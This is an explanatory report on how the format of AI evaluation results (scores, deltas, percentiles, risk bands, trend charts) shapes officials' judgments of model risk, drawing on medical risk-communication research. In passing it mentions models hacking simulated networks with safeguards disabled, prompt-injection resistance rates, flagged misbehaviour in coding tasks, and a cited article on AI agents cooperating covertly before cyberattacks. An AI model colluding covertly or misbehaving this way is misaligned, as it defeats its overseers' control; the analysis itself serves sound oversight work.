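# How the display of AI evaluation results shapes decision makers' judgments of risk

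## AI evaluation results and the forms in which they are shown

An AI evaluation tests an AI model on a defined set of tasks. The result is the measured outcome, such as the share of tasks the model solves. Developers and government institutes publish these results around the release of new models, and officials and company leaders use them to judge how dangerous a model could be.

The same evaluation result can appear as a score, a change from the previous model, a percentile among human experts, a point on a chart or a risk category. The display format is the form that a reader sees. Researchers in health, climate communication, public administration and finance have run many experiments on display formats, but hardly any of these experiments have used AI results.

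### What the tests measure

Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets readers compare models. The well-known benchmark GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, concludes that a high score supports the narrow claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Such a score does not establish that the model reasons like a scientist in general. A better chart would not make the broader claim valid, because the test does not measure general scientific reasoning.

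A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one developer's cyber tests, which included "capture-the-flag" challenges, where the model must break into software to find a hidden text. These challenges ranged from undergraduate to professional difficulty. Eight further challenges covered reconnaissance, building and using tools, and avoiding detection.

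Tests of biological risk rely more on human judgment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published by Anthropic, combines automated virology tests with exercises in which experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model. The experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist).

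A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safety measures at release. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long. The company ran most of the tests itself and chose how to display the results.

### Decisions that rest on the results

Developers tie their safeguards to thresholds, levels of capability at which a company's policy or a law requires further protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of these weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new types. Anthropic treated its September 2026 model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted users as Mythos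 5.1, which has looser restrictions.

Companies also use evaluation results to decide how to handle a model internally. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored its actions even in internal use, and paused internal work that did not yet comply.

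Governments also use AI evaluation results. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in December 2026 to reassess their resilience after two OpenAI models defeated a government test network.

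Evaluation scores alone are rarely enough to judge a model's risk. When Anthropic assessed whether its model could automate AI research, the most important evidence was its staff's daily experience of working with the model. The company also calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient for judging risk. An executive with first-hand knowledge of a model presumably depends less on how a score is displayed than an official who has only the published results.

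### The forms in current use

An absolute score is the result itself. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images. A human baseline is the score of people who took the same test. Anthropic presents the model's score alongside a human baseline of 0.221, the average score for experts.

When a test repeats one hard task, the score is a count of successes. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run.

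A delta is the difference between a model's score and that of an earlier model, in points or relative to the earlier score. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can calculate the change from these figures. The overview of the system card gives a delta without the underlying figures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as with the previous model.

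A percentile is the share of a comparison group, usually human experts, that the model outscores. For a task on predicting and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic set its threshold for notable capability at the 75th percentile of results from 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning and biology. Mythos 5.1 passed that threshold on both parts of the task, and the 90th percentile on prediction.

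Government reports often compare a model with its rivals and express the gap as time. In a spring 2026 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI described the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and reported a lag of 4 to 7 months. It gave a range because the model matched one rival on short tasks and an older one on long attacks.

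Such lags come from trend charts, which plot the results of successive models against their release dates. The vertical axis may show a score, an index built from many tests, or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a 400-point increase on the index corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task (CAISI, 2026).

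Many charts include intervals for statistical uncertainty. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its own capability index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The model's two predecessors scored 160.73 and 159.46, both inside that interval.

A risk band replaces a range of scores or findings with a category, such as "critical". Anthropic used bands when it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. A band can also contain finer thresholds. For example, the Future of Life Institute recorded a model that had reached neither of its developer's cyber levels but had crossed an early-warning line for one of them.

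The same set of runs can be reported in different forms, and these can leave different impressions. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. The average gives the impression of a model that gets a little over halfway, while the count of completed attacks shows that it usually failed but succeeded once, which is what a defender of a weak network most needs to know. On a separate test of exploiting software flaws, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. But Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

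### One invented result in every form

Suppose an old model solves 48 of 100 tasks on a dangerous-capability evaluation and a new one solves 62. The score rises by 14 percentage points, or 29% relative to the old score (14/48). Failures fall from 52 to 38, a drop of 27% (14/52).

To show the result as a percentile, suppose also that expert scores are normally distributed with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12. The old model scores 7 points below the mean and the new one 7 points above it, or 0.58 standard deviations either way. This puts the old model at about the 28th percentile of experts and the new one at about the 72nd. The jump of 44 percentile places looks far larger than the 14-point gain because many experts score close to the mean.

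If the developer's threshold is 70%, both models are "below threshold". For the score of 62%, the usual approximate 95% interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or roughly 52% to 72%. This treats the 100 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. The upper end of the interval is above the threshold, which the "below threshold" band does not show.

| Display | What the reader sees | A different result that would look the same |
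|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 62 of 100 solved | An old score of 20, or of 61 |
| Delta in points | +14 points | 2 to 16, or 84 to 98 |
| Relative delta | +29% | 7 to 9, or 70 to 90 |
| Change in failures | 27% fewer failures | 89 to 92 |
| Percentile | 28th to 72nd | 68 to 82, if experts average 75 |
| Score with interval | 62 (52 to 72) | An old score of 20, or of 61 |
| Risk band | "Below threshold" | Any score from 0 to 69 |

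A trend chart needs release dates as well. If the two models came out six months apart, a straight line through their scores would reach 70 about three and a half months after the newer release. That forecast may be poor because it rests on two points, but it shows the model scores reaching the threshold soon, whereas the label "below threshold" might reassure readers.

On an index like CAISI's, a rise in the success rate from 48% to 62% would be about 100 points, assuming for simplicity that all tasks are equally hard. The odds of success would increase by a factor of 1.77, from 48/52 to 62/38.

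### Format effects and omission effects

Two displays are equivalent when a reader could work out each from the other. For scores out of 100, "48, then 62" is equivalent to "48, then 14 more" and to "52 failures, then 38". If people judge the new model more dangerous after seeing one of these displays than after seeing another, the difference is a format effect, caused by the display alone.

A bare "+14 points" is not equivalent to a display that gives both scores, such as "48, then 62", because it omits the level. The same gain could take a model from 2 to 16, where it still fails most of the test, or from 84 to 98, where it passes nearly all of it. Readers who respond differently to the two displays may therefore be showing an omission effect, which is a response to the information the bare difference leaves out.

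Two displays can contain equivalent information but take different amounts of effort to interpret. A reader given both "+29%" and "27% fewer failures" can work out the old score, though neither figure is enough alone. If the old score is x, then 0.29x equals 0.27(100 − x), so x is about 48. Hardly anyone would do that algebra while reading a briefing. Experiments on format effects are interesting because they show which of the available facts readers actually take in.

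OpenAI tested whether hostile instructions hidden in documents or websites could take over its models, and reported that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a gain of 3.56 percentage points, or equivalently a 94% fall in successful attacks, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Anyone can compute both descriptions from the two original figures, so a reader who finds "94% fewer successful attacks" more impressive than a 3.56-point gain shows a format effect. OpenAI's phrase "roughly half as many flags", however, omits the counts. It could describe a fall from 2,000 flags to 1,000 or from 20 to 10, and these call for different levels of concern.

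Displayed results can also omit the conditions of the test. In *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Thesis9 lists what the headline of 12 successes in 12 attempts leaves out: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An official who learns this may well rightly conclude that the public version poses less immediate danger than the headline suggests.

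### When a changed judgment is an error

When two displays contain different information, readers should respond to the difference, so a change of judgment is not by itself a mistake. When the displays are equivalent, a change does reveal a problem, because readers have drawn two conclusions from the same facts, but it doesn't show which conclusion is better. A count of failures may frighten people unduly, or it may make them notice a risk they overlooked when they saw the score. Readers may also infer something from the choice of display. If a company reports only relative gains, a sceptical official might reasonably suspect that the levels are unflattering.

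The obvious standard for comparing displays is how close they bring readers' judgments to the truth. This standard is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody knows the true probability that a given model will contribute to a catastrophe. Experimenters can ask questions with known answers, such as how many tasks the model failed or whether the interval includes the threshold. Correct answers show that readers understood the result, but not that they judged the danger accurately.

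Judgments should also change when results really differ and stay the same when the difference is noise. In the invented case, the label "below threshold" hides a real difference because it covers both 48 and 62. A display can also exaggerate a trivial gap. On the virology test, Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 for Mythos 5. Anthropic does not regard gaps of this size as meaningful, and Mythos 5 and another earlier model, Opus 5, changed places in the ranking when the company updated the test. A headline about a decline from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have misled readers.

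Consistency across equivalent displays is the easiest standard to check because it doesn't require knowing the true risk. It is also the easiest to meet without learning anything from the results, as an official would by rating every model "moderately dangerous". Consistency is therefore useful only alongside some accuracy or sensitivity.

### Direct evidence on AI results

As of early December 2026, no published randomized experiment appears to have varied how AI evaluation results are displayed and measured how dangerous officials or AI company leaders judged the model to be. A few studies come close, but each differs in the material shown or the people reading it.

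The closest study is *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which compared a short card with a full report. Developers, compliance experts and ordinary people used one or the other to recommend or reject a proposed AI system. Which document they used strongly affected the quality of their work. Opinions of the two varied, with some participants finding the card too brief and one compliance expert preferring the report because it allowed a more thorough analysis. The documents described the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI, not a model's test results. A short card also omits much of what a long report contains, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of leaving information out.

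Another experiment measured concern about AI directly. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individual victims raised it more than statistical ones did. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis showed that this accounted for the difference in concern. The experiment shows that presentation can change how the public perceives AI risk. But it did not compare two displays of the same measurement, and officials who read system cards as part of their job may react less strongly.

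*RiskLens* (2026) concerns a decision aid, which is something added to the material to help the reader judge. The system finds past AI incidents relevant to a new product. Its developers studied how it affected 21 participants' approach to risk assessment, but they did not vary how scores were displayed.

There is more advice on how to report evaluation results than experimental evidence that the advice works. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, observes that a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good, and that comparing a model with others reveals little about its absolute capability. He asks for context, including the change since earlier versions and the likely trajectory. This sensible proposal would fix several of the omissions described above, but he does not test whether the additions improve readers' judgments. *Applications of Risk Science to AI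 Fairness Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing designs for AI impact cards cover the likelihood and severity of harms but include little about the uncertainty of those estimates.

Evidence on format effects must therefore come mainly from other fields, and often from readers with less expertise and less at stake. Findings about what readers can work out from a display should carry over best, because if a display omits the level of risk, neither a minister nor a patient can work it out from that display. The size of any shift in perceived danger is much less certain to carry over.

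Some officials use displays that the public cannot see. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in August 2026 and decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

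## Scores shown as levels and as changes from the previous model

There are several ways to calculate the change from an old model's score to a new one's. The same two scores can give a large number or a small one depending on the method, and different methods often give different answers about which of two models has improved more.

### Four formulas for the same improvement

Let p be the old model's score and q the new model's, both as fractions of tasks solved. The point change is q − p. The relative change is the point change divided by the old score, (q − p)/p. The relative reduction in failures is the point change divided by the share of tasks the old model failed, (q − p)/(1 − p).

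The fourth formula uses odds, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. A model that solves 75 of 100 tasks has odds of 3 to 1. The change in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the new odds minus that of the old odds, or ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)). CAISI's index uses the same scale in different units.

| Old and new score | Point change | Relative change | Reduction in failures | Change in log-odds |
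|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 4 points | 200% | 4% | 1.14 |
| 48% to 62% | 14 points | 29% | 27% | 0.57 |
| 94% to 97% | 3 points | 3% | 50% | 0.72 |

Each of these formulas ranks the three improvements in a different order. The gain from 48% to 62% ranks first by percentage points and last by log-odds. The gain from 94% to 97% halves the failures, though it looks trivial in points.

The measures disagree because they divide by different quantities. Relative change divides by the old score, so it is large when that score is close to zero. The reduction in failures divides by the old failure rate, so it is large when the old score is close to 100%. Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale, so one extra point at 95% moves the log-odds about five times as far as one extra point at 50%.

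Medical statistics has the same problem. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, describe two types of contraceptive pill, one that causes blood clots in 6 of 20,000 women and another that causes them in 3 of 20,000. Switching to the safer pill means three fewer women in 20,000 get clots, which can be reported as a 50% drop in the number of women with clots or a 0.015% rise in the number without them.

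### From test scores to completed tasks

The most useful formula depends on what someone would do with the model. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the model's chance of completing each step equals its test score, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the score raised to the tenth power. A 3-point rise in the score, from 94% to 97%, increases that chance by 20 points, from 54% to 74%. A 14-point rise, from 48% to 62%, increases it by less than one point, from 0.06% to 0.84%.

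The calculation is different for attackers who can retry without being caught. If a task has one step and the attacker needs to succeed only once, a score of 2% gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and a score of 6% gives a 95% chance. The rise from 2% to 6% therefore helps this attacker a great deal. A rise from 94% to 97% hardly helps, because one or two attempts are usually enough at 94%.

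Both calculations assume that successes are independent, which may not be true in real tests. If a model either understands an attack or doesn't, its failures will cluster, and in the extreme case a 3-point gain on single steps adds only 3 points to the success rate for the whole attack. One very hard step can also block an attack no matter how much the model improves on the others. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than calculated. Testers can avoid these assumptions by running the whole attack, as the AI Security Institute does with its simulated networks.

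Readers are unlikely to make such conversions in their heads. Larrick and Soll (2008) found that people tend to assume fuel use falls in a straight line as miles per gallon rises, so they undervalue replacing the least efficient cars. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 saves 500 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 saves only 200, although the improvement looks bigger. Larrick and Soll recommended showing fuel used per distance instead. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be to report how often the model completes the whole harmful task. The study supports the general point that people misread curved relationships, but its participants were judging cars, so it gives no estimate of how far an official would misjudge a model.

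### The objection that scores only rank models

The calculations so far assume that equal gaps in score represent equal differences in capability. A common objection is that benchmark scores are ordinal, meaning that they only rank models. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and the step from 9 to 10 is far larger in physical hardness than most of the steps below it. If benchmark scores are like this, a gain of 14 points could be a small advance in capability at one level and a huge one at another.

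Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Fifty take a skilled person less than ten minutes, forty take about an hour, and ten take about forty hours. Assume for simplicity that a model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it. If one model's limit is 50 minutes and the next model's is 70 minutes, the score rises from 50% to 90%. If the model after that has a limit of 30 hours, the score stays at 90%. The test never ranks the models in the wrong order, but the size of each change in score depends mainly on how many tasks of each length its designers included.

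Even if a score measured success on cyber tasks perfectly, officials care about something wider, such as how much harm an attacker could do with the model. The relationship between the score and that harm could take almost any shape. A model might be nearly useless to an attacker until it is very reliable, or occasional success might already be enough, so that further gains add little.

One good reply to this objection is that the number of tasks solved is a real quantity, and sometimes close to the quantity of interest. If the test consists of software flaws like those in actual use, a model that exploits 14 more of them has become concretely more capable. The objection is strongest when a score stands for a broad ability, such as skill in biology, and weaker when the test closely resembles the harm.

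Another reply is to use item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. It models the chance that a test-taker solves a task as an S-shaped function of the gap between ability and difficulty. The function is usually logistic, so the log-odds of success equal a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With enough models and tasks, analysts can estimate all three quantities. Equal increases in C then correspond to equal increases in the log-odds of success on any given task.

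The reply succeeds only if the assumed curve is right. Another S-shaped curve may fit the same results about as well but space the models differently. Changing the curve usually has little effect on the overall pattern, but it can change how two neighbouring gains compare, which is what a reader of score changes wants to know. Even a scale that spaces models correctly by their ability to solve test tasks does not measure how dangerous they are.

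The objection seems right about deltas taken alone but too strong as a reason to ignore scores. Officials who know that a model has gone from failing an attack to completing it can draw a conclusion even if the scale's intervals are unequal. The objection also applies to reassuring numbers as much as to alarming ones, because a small delta does not necessarily mean a small gain in capability.

### How health officials responded to the same trial results

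The closest evidence on officials comes from British health care. In a *BMJ* study, Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) sent a postal questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies in the Anglia and Oxford region. They asked how willing the members were to fund a breast screening programme or a rehabilitation programme for heart patients, and presented the same research results in four ways.

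The relative risk reduction was the percentage by which the programme cut the rate of bad outcomes. The absolute risk reduction was the difference, in percentage points, between the rates with and without the programme. The third version was the proportion of patients who avoided the bad outcome. The last was the number needed to treat, which is the number of people who must receive the programme to prevent one bad outcome.

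Members were significantly more willing to fund both programmes when they saw the relative risk reduction than when they saw any other version. The gap was wider for breast screening, which aims to prevent a rarer outcome.

The rarer the outcome, the more the relative reduction differs from the absolute reduction and the number needed to treat, and the more room there is for the display to change a decision. If b is the rate of bad outcomes without the programme and r is the relative reduction, the absolute reduction is r × b and the number needed to treat is 1/(r × b). If a programme cuts deaths by 25% and 20% of patients would otherwise die, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, and 20 people need treatment to prevent one death. If only 0.2% would otherwise die, the same 25% relative reduction is an absolute reduction of 0.05 points, and 2,000 people need treatment to prevent one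 death.

A similar case in AI is a dangerous-capability evaluation on which models still score near zero. A rise from 1% to 2% is a gain of one point and also a doubling. Fahey and colleagues' result suggests that an official who reads about a doubling will take the change more seriously than one who reads about a one-point gain. This is an inference, because the health authority members were judging the benefit of a programme, while an official reading a system card is judging a danger. The members were also answering a questionnaire about what they would fund, with no money at stake. Still, few experiments have used readers so similar to the officials who receive AI evaluation results, and the members were experienced in weighing evidence about public programmes.

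Missing information may explain part of the difference. A relative risk reduction does not show how common the bad outcome is, so readers cannot calculate the absolute reduction from it alone. Members who saw only "25% fewer deaths" may have guessed the death rate, and if they guessed too high, their enthusiasm was reasonable given what they knew. Supplying the rate would then solve the problem. If the effect persists when readers have both rates, more information will not be enough.

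### What the reviews found

Many later experiments compared the same formats. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) pooled them in Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a systematic review of 35 studies with 83 comparisons. They expressed each result as a standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation of the responses. This lets reviewers combine studies that used different questionnaires.

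| Comparison | Better understood | Seemed larger | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative over absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction over number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction over number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

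The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A difference of 0.66 is substantial, and if responses follow a normal distribution, it means that the average person who read the relative reduction found the treatment more persuasive than about 75% of those who read the absolute reduction did. The effect on the perceived size of the benefit is less certain, since its interval runs from almost zero to 0.79.

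Readers understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well on average, though the confidence interval is wide. This counts against the idea that relative figures persuade people only by confusing them. Readers may understand that deaths fell by half and give that more weight than a fall of 5 percentage points.

The last row shows that a format can make a change seem larger without making people much more likely to act on it. Readers thought a reduction was considerably larger when it was given as an absolute reduction than as the equivalent number needed to treat, but the absolute reduction persuaded them hardly any more. An experiment on AI evaluation results would therefore need to ask officials both how dangerous the model seems and what they would do, such as whether they would delay a release.

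The Cochrane review found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, which is some reason to expect that expertise alone won't protect readers of system cards. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality, and none of the comparisons measured actual behaviour.

The review set out to cover policy makers, but it reports that none of its studies involved any. This is puzzling because the 182 health authority members in Fahey's 1995 survey decided on funding and would ordinarily count as policy makers. The reviewers may have excluded the survey or classed the members as health professionals, but it is unclear from their summary which they did. Either way, the pooled figures contain no separate estimate for policy makers, so the 1995 survey should be treated as separate evidence about them.

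A newer review reached more cautious conclusions. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers 99 articles on how well people find, remember, compare, classify and calculate with single probabilities. It is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which has reviewed experiments on presenting health numbers to patients and the public. The reviewers scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10 and called the evidence strong only when at least two credible findings agreed. They rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient, often because the studies differed too much to compare. The project treats differences between two probabilities, the medical counterpart of a delta, as a separate task, so this article does not overturn the Cochrane figures.

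The review found that people calculate better from bar charts with the numbers printed on them than from either bars or numbers alone, and better from rates that share a denominator. Readers must do extra work to compare 11 successes in 11 runs for one model with 6 in 10 for another. In one large experiment in the review, each additional decimal place made a percentage harder to remember. A busy official may therefore remember rounded scores more easily than scores such as 96.23% and 99.79%, although rounding near 100% can hide most of the change in failures.

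There is little evidence that printing the difference between two scores next to them helps readers. In one credible experiment, adding the arithmetic difference to a table of drug risks did not change how well people found or recalled the numbers, though the researchers had also added verbal labels, which makes the result harder to interpret. In another, people remembered their risk of heart disease better after two weeks when they saw it as a "heart age" and the gap from their real age than when they saw two percentages and the difference between them. Ancker and colleagues were assessing memory and arithmetic in these cases, so neither result shows whether printing the difference improves judgments of risk.

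### Relative figures outside the laboratory

The reviewed experiments did not measure behaviour, but a real case gives some evidence about it. In October 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and directors of public health, and reached the media. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer recount that many women stopped taking the pill. The following year there were about 26,000 more conceptions and 13,600 more abortions, after abortions had been falling for several years. The absolute increase in risk was 3 in 20,000 women, and pregnancy itself carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill.

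The episode suggests that a relative figure from an official body can lead to large and harmful decisions. But no comparable group of women received the absolute figures instead, so the episode cannot show how much of the reaction was due to the display. Some women might have stopped anyway after hearing that a safety committee was worried.

The same distortion can affect only one side of a comparison. In *Risk Communication in Health*, Bodemer and Gaissmaier call it mismatched framing when a medical article gives a treatment's benefits as relative reductions, which look large, and its side effects in absolute terms, which look small. To show how relative figures can mislead, they cite a trial of prostate cancer screening whose press release reported a 20% reduction in deaths from the disease. That meant one fewer death for every 1,410 men screened, or roughly 4 deaths instead of 5. Doctors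 treated 48 of those men unnecessarily.

An AI report could create the same mismatch using only accurate numbers. For example, a new model's safeguards might let through 2% of harmful requests, down from 4% for the old model, while its score on a dangerous task rises from 48% to 62%. The developer could report "half as many safeguard failures" and "a 14-point rise in capability". If getting past the safeguards and completing the task are independent events, a harmful request succeeds 1.9% of the time with the old model (0.04 × 0.48) and 1.2% of the time with the new one (0.02 × 0.62), a fall of about 35%. A reader given both changes in relative terms could get the same result by multiplying them (0.5 × 1.29 = 0.65). The new model is safer per request, but a reader couldn't tell that from one relative figure and one point change. The total harm would also depend on how many requests attackers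 make.

### When the outcome is frightening

The research on drugs mostly concerns benefits, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations concern outcomes that people dread, such as biological attacks. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) tested whether dread changes how people respond to relative risks.

In their first study, 85 psychology students saw graphs of how a risk multiplied with greater exposure. The data points were identical, but some graphs had labels about smoking and lung cancer and others had labels about driving speed and car crashes. The students rated the risk at a lower and a higher level of exposure. They rated lung cancer as riskier overall, but their ratings rose less between the two levels for cancer, the more frightening outcome, than for crashes.

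A second study presented the information to 100 participants as a written statement, a table or a graph. The difference between the two hazards was larger with the single written statement than with the graph.

If officials react in the same way, a system card that reports a relative increase on a bioweapons test may alarm them almost equally whether the increase is modest or large. They would respond more proportionately to the same figures for an ordinary coding test. This insensitivity to the size of the increase would differ from the error Fahey and colleagues found, in which the display pushed all of readers' judgments in one direction. A graph might make readers more sensitive to the difference.

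But there are other explanations. Ratings that start high have less room to rise. A relative risk also omits the underlying rate, so the students had to rely on their own beliefs about how common lung cancer and car crashes are. Professional evaluators who deal with biological threats every day may also react less emotionally than students.

### The claim that a new model adds little risk

Developers and officials sometimes argue that a new model adds little risk over the last one, which can be true even when the total risk is unacceptable. A model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 10% to 10.5% adds half a percentage point, as does one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.6%. A decision maker would want to know the total risk as well as the increase before approving a release.

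The claim is strongest when the older model will remain available. If anyone can already download it, refusing to release a slightly stronger model prevents only the additional harm, so that is the right harm to weigh. The claim is weaker when the company runs the older model on its own computers, because the company could also reduce the existing risk by withdrawing that model or adding safeguards. A small increase in risk also doesn't show that the earlier release was wise.

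The size of the increase also depends on the model or situation chosen for comparison. For the contraceptive pill, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the risk of clots at 6 in 20,000 with the newer pill, 3 with the older pill, 2 with no pill and 12 in pregnancy. The newer pill therefore doubles the risk compared with the older pill, triples it compared with no pill and halves it compared with pregnancy. Likewise, an AI model can look harmless when compared with its predecessor even if it would look dangerous when compared with a web search.

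A small change in a test score is also weak evidence of a small change in risk. In the ten-step attack, a gain of 3 points near the top of the test raised the chance of success by 20 points. A developer who claims that a new model adds little risk would need to show that it and the previous model perform similarly on complete harmful tasks, and that the test is precise enough to detect a difference that matters, since a small test can miss one.

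### How small deltas accumulate

A series of claims of little added risk can hide a large change, even when each claim is true. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks on a dangerous-capability evaluation, each of its eight successors solves 4 more than the one before, and the developer reports only the change from the previous model. The last column assumes a ten-step attack of the kind described earlier, with independent and equally hard steps.

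| Model | Score | Reported change | Relative change | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – | 0.01% |
| First successor | 44% | +4 points | +10.0% | 0.03% |
| Fourth successor | 56% | +4 points | +7.7% | 0.3% |
| Seventh successor | 68% | +4 points | +6.3% | 2.1% |
| Eighth successor | 72% | +4 points | +5.9% | 3.7% |

The score rises by the same modest amount in each report, but over the series it rises by 32 points and crosses a threshold of 70%. The chance of completing the ten-step attack goes from about 1 in 10,000 to nearly 4 in 100. The relative gain shrinks with each release, so a reader who follows only relative gains might conclude that progress is slowing, even as the score approaches the threshold.

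The eight relative changes sum to 61%, but the score has risen by 80% overall, because each percentage applies to a larger base than the last. Changes in points and in log-odds do sum to the total change. Relative increases in risk compound in the same way. If each release raised the chance of a serious incident by 10% relative to the previous release, the chance would more than double after eight releases.

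Statistical noise makes the problem worse. If each model were tested on a fresh sample of 100 tasks, the 95% interval around the difference between successive models would be about 14 points either way. A 4-point gain would then be statistically insignificant in every report, even though the total gain of 32 points, with an interval of about 13 points either way, is far too large to be noise. Testing all the models on the same tasks would usually make the comparisons more precise, but a small enough gain would still go undetected.

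Anthropic's capability index illustrates how small gains could add up. The gains between the last three models were 1.27 and 1.25 points, both small compared with the interval for the newest model. Six more releases with similar gains would raise the score from 161.98 to about 169.5, just above the top of that interval, without a clear jump in any single release. This is only an illustration, since gains may speed up, slow down or reverse. Small changes add up only when they are consistently in one direction, because random rises and falls largely cancel out.

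A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor would miss such a drift. For example, if a company required a full safety review whenever a new model scored at least 10 points above its predecessor, none of the eight releases would trigger one. If the company instead compared each model with the last one that had a full review, the third successor would trigger a review because it scores 12 points above the original.

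Reports can solve much of the problem by showing the current score and the changes from both the previous model and a fixed earlier model. The comparison with the fixed model stops working when developers replace a test that has become too easy, because gains on the old and new tests are in different units. Running at least one older model on the new test lets officials see how far the current model's score is from that of a model whose risks are better known. Points on the two tests are still not interchangeable, for the reasons given in the ordinal-scale objection.

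## Percentiles and comparisons with human experts or rival models

A score of 52% on a virology test means little to an official who has never seen the test. Developers can give it meaning by comparing the model with people who took the same test or with models from other companies. These comparisons are easy to understand, but their results depend on who took the test and how good the other models are.

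### How testers calculate a percentile

To find a model's percentile, testers give the same questions to a group of people and calculate the share who score lower than the model. Without the individual scores, they can estimate that share from the group's mean m and standard deviation s. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a model that scores x is at percentile 100 × Φ((x − m)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

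Near the mean, each extra point of score adds about 40 percentile places divided by the standard deviation. For the invented experts described earlier, with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12, that is 3.3 places per point, which is why a rise from 48 to 62 moved the model 44 places. Far above the mean, each point adds fewer places because fewer experts have scores in that range. A five-point gain takes a model from the 50th percentile to the 66th if it starts at 55, from the 95th to the 98th if it starts at 75, and from the 99.8th to the 99.96th if it starts at 90.

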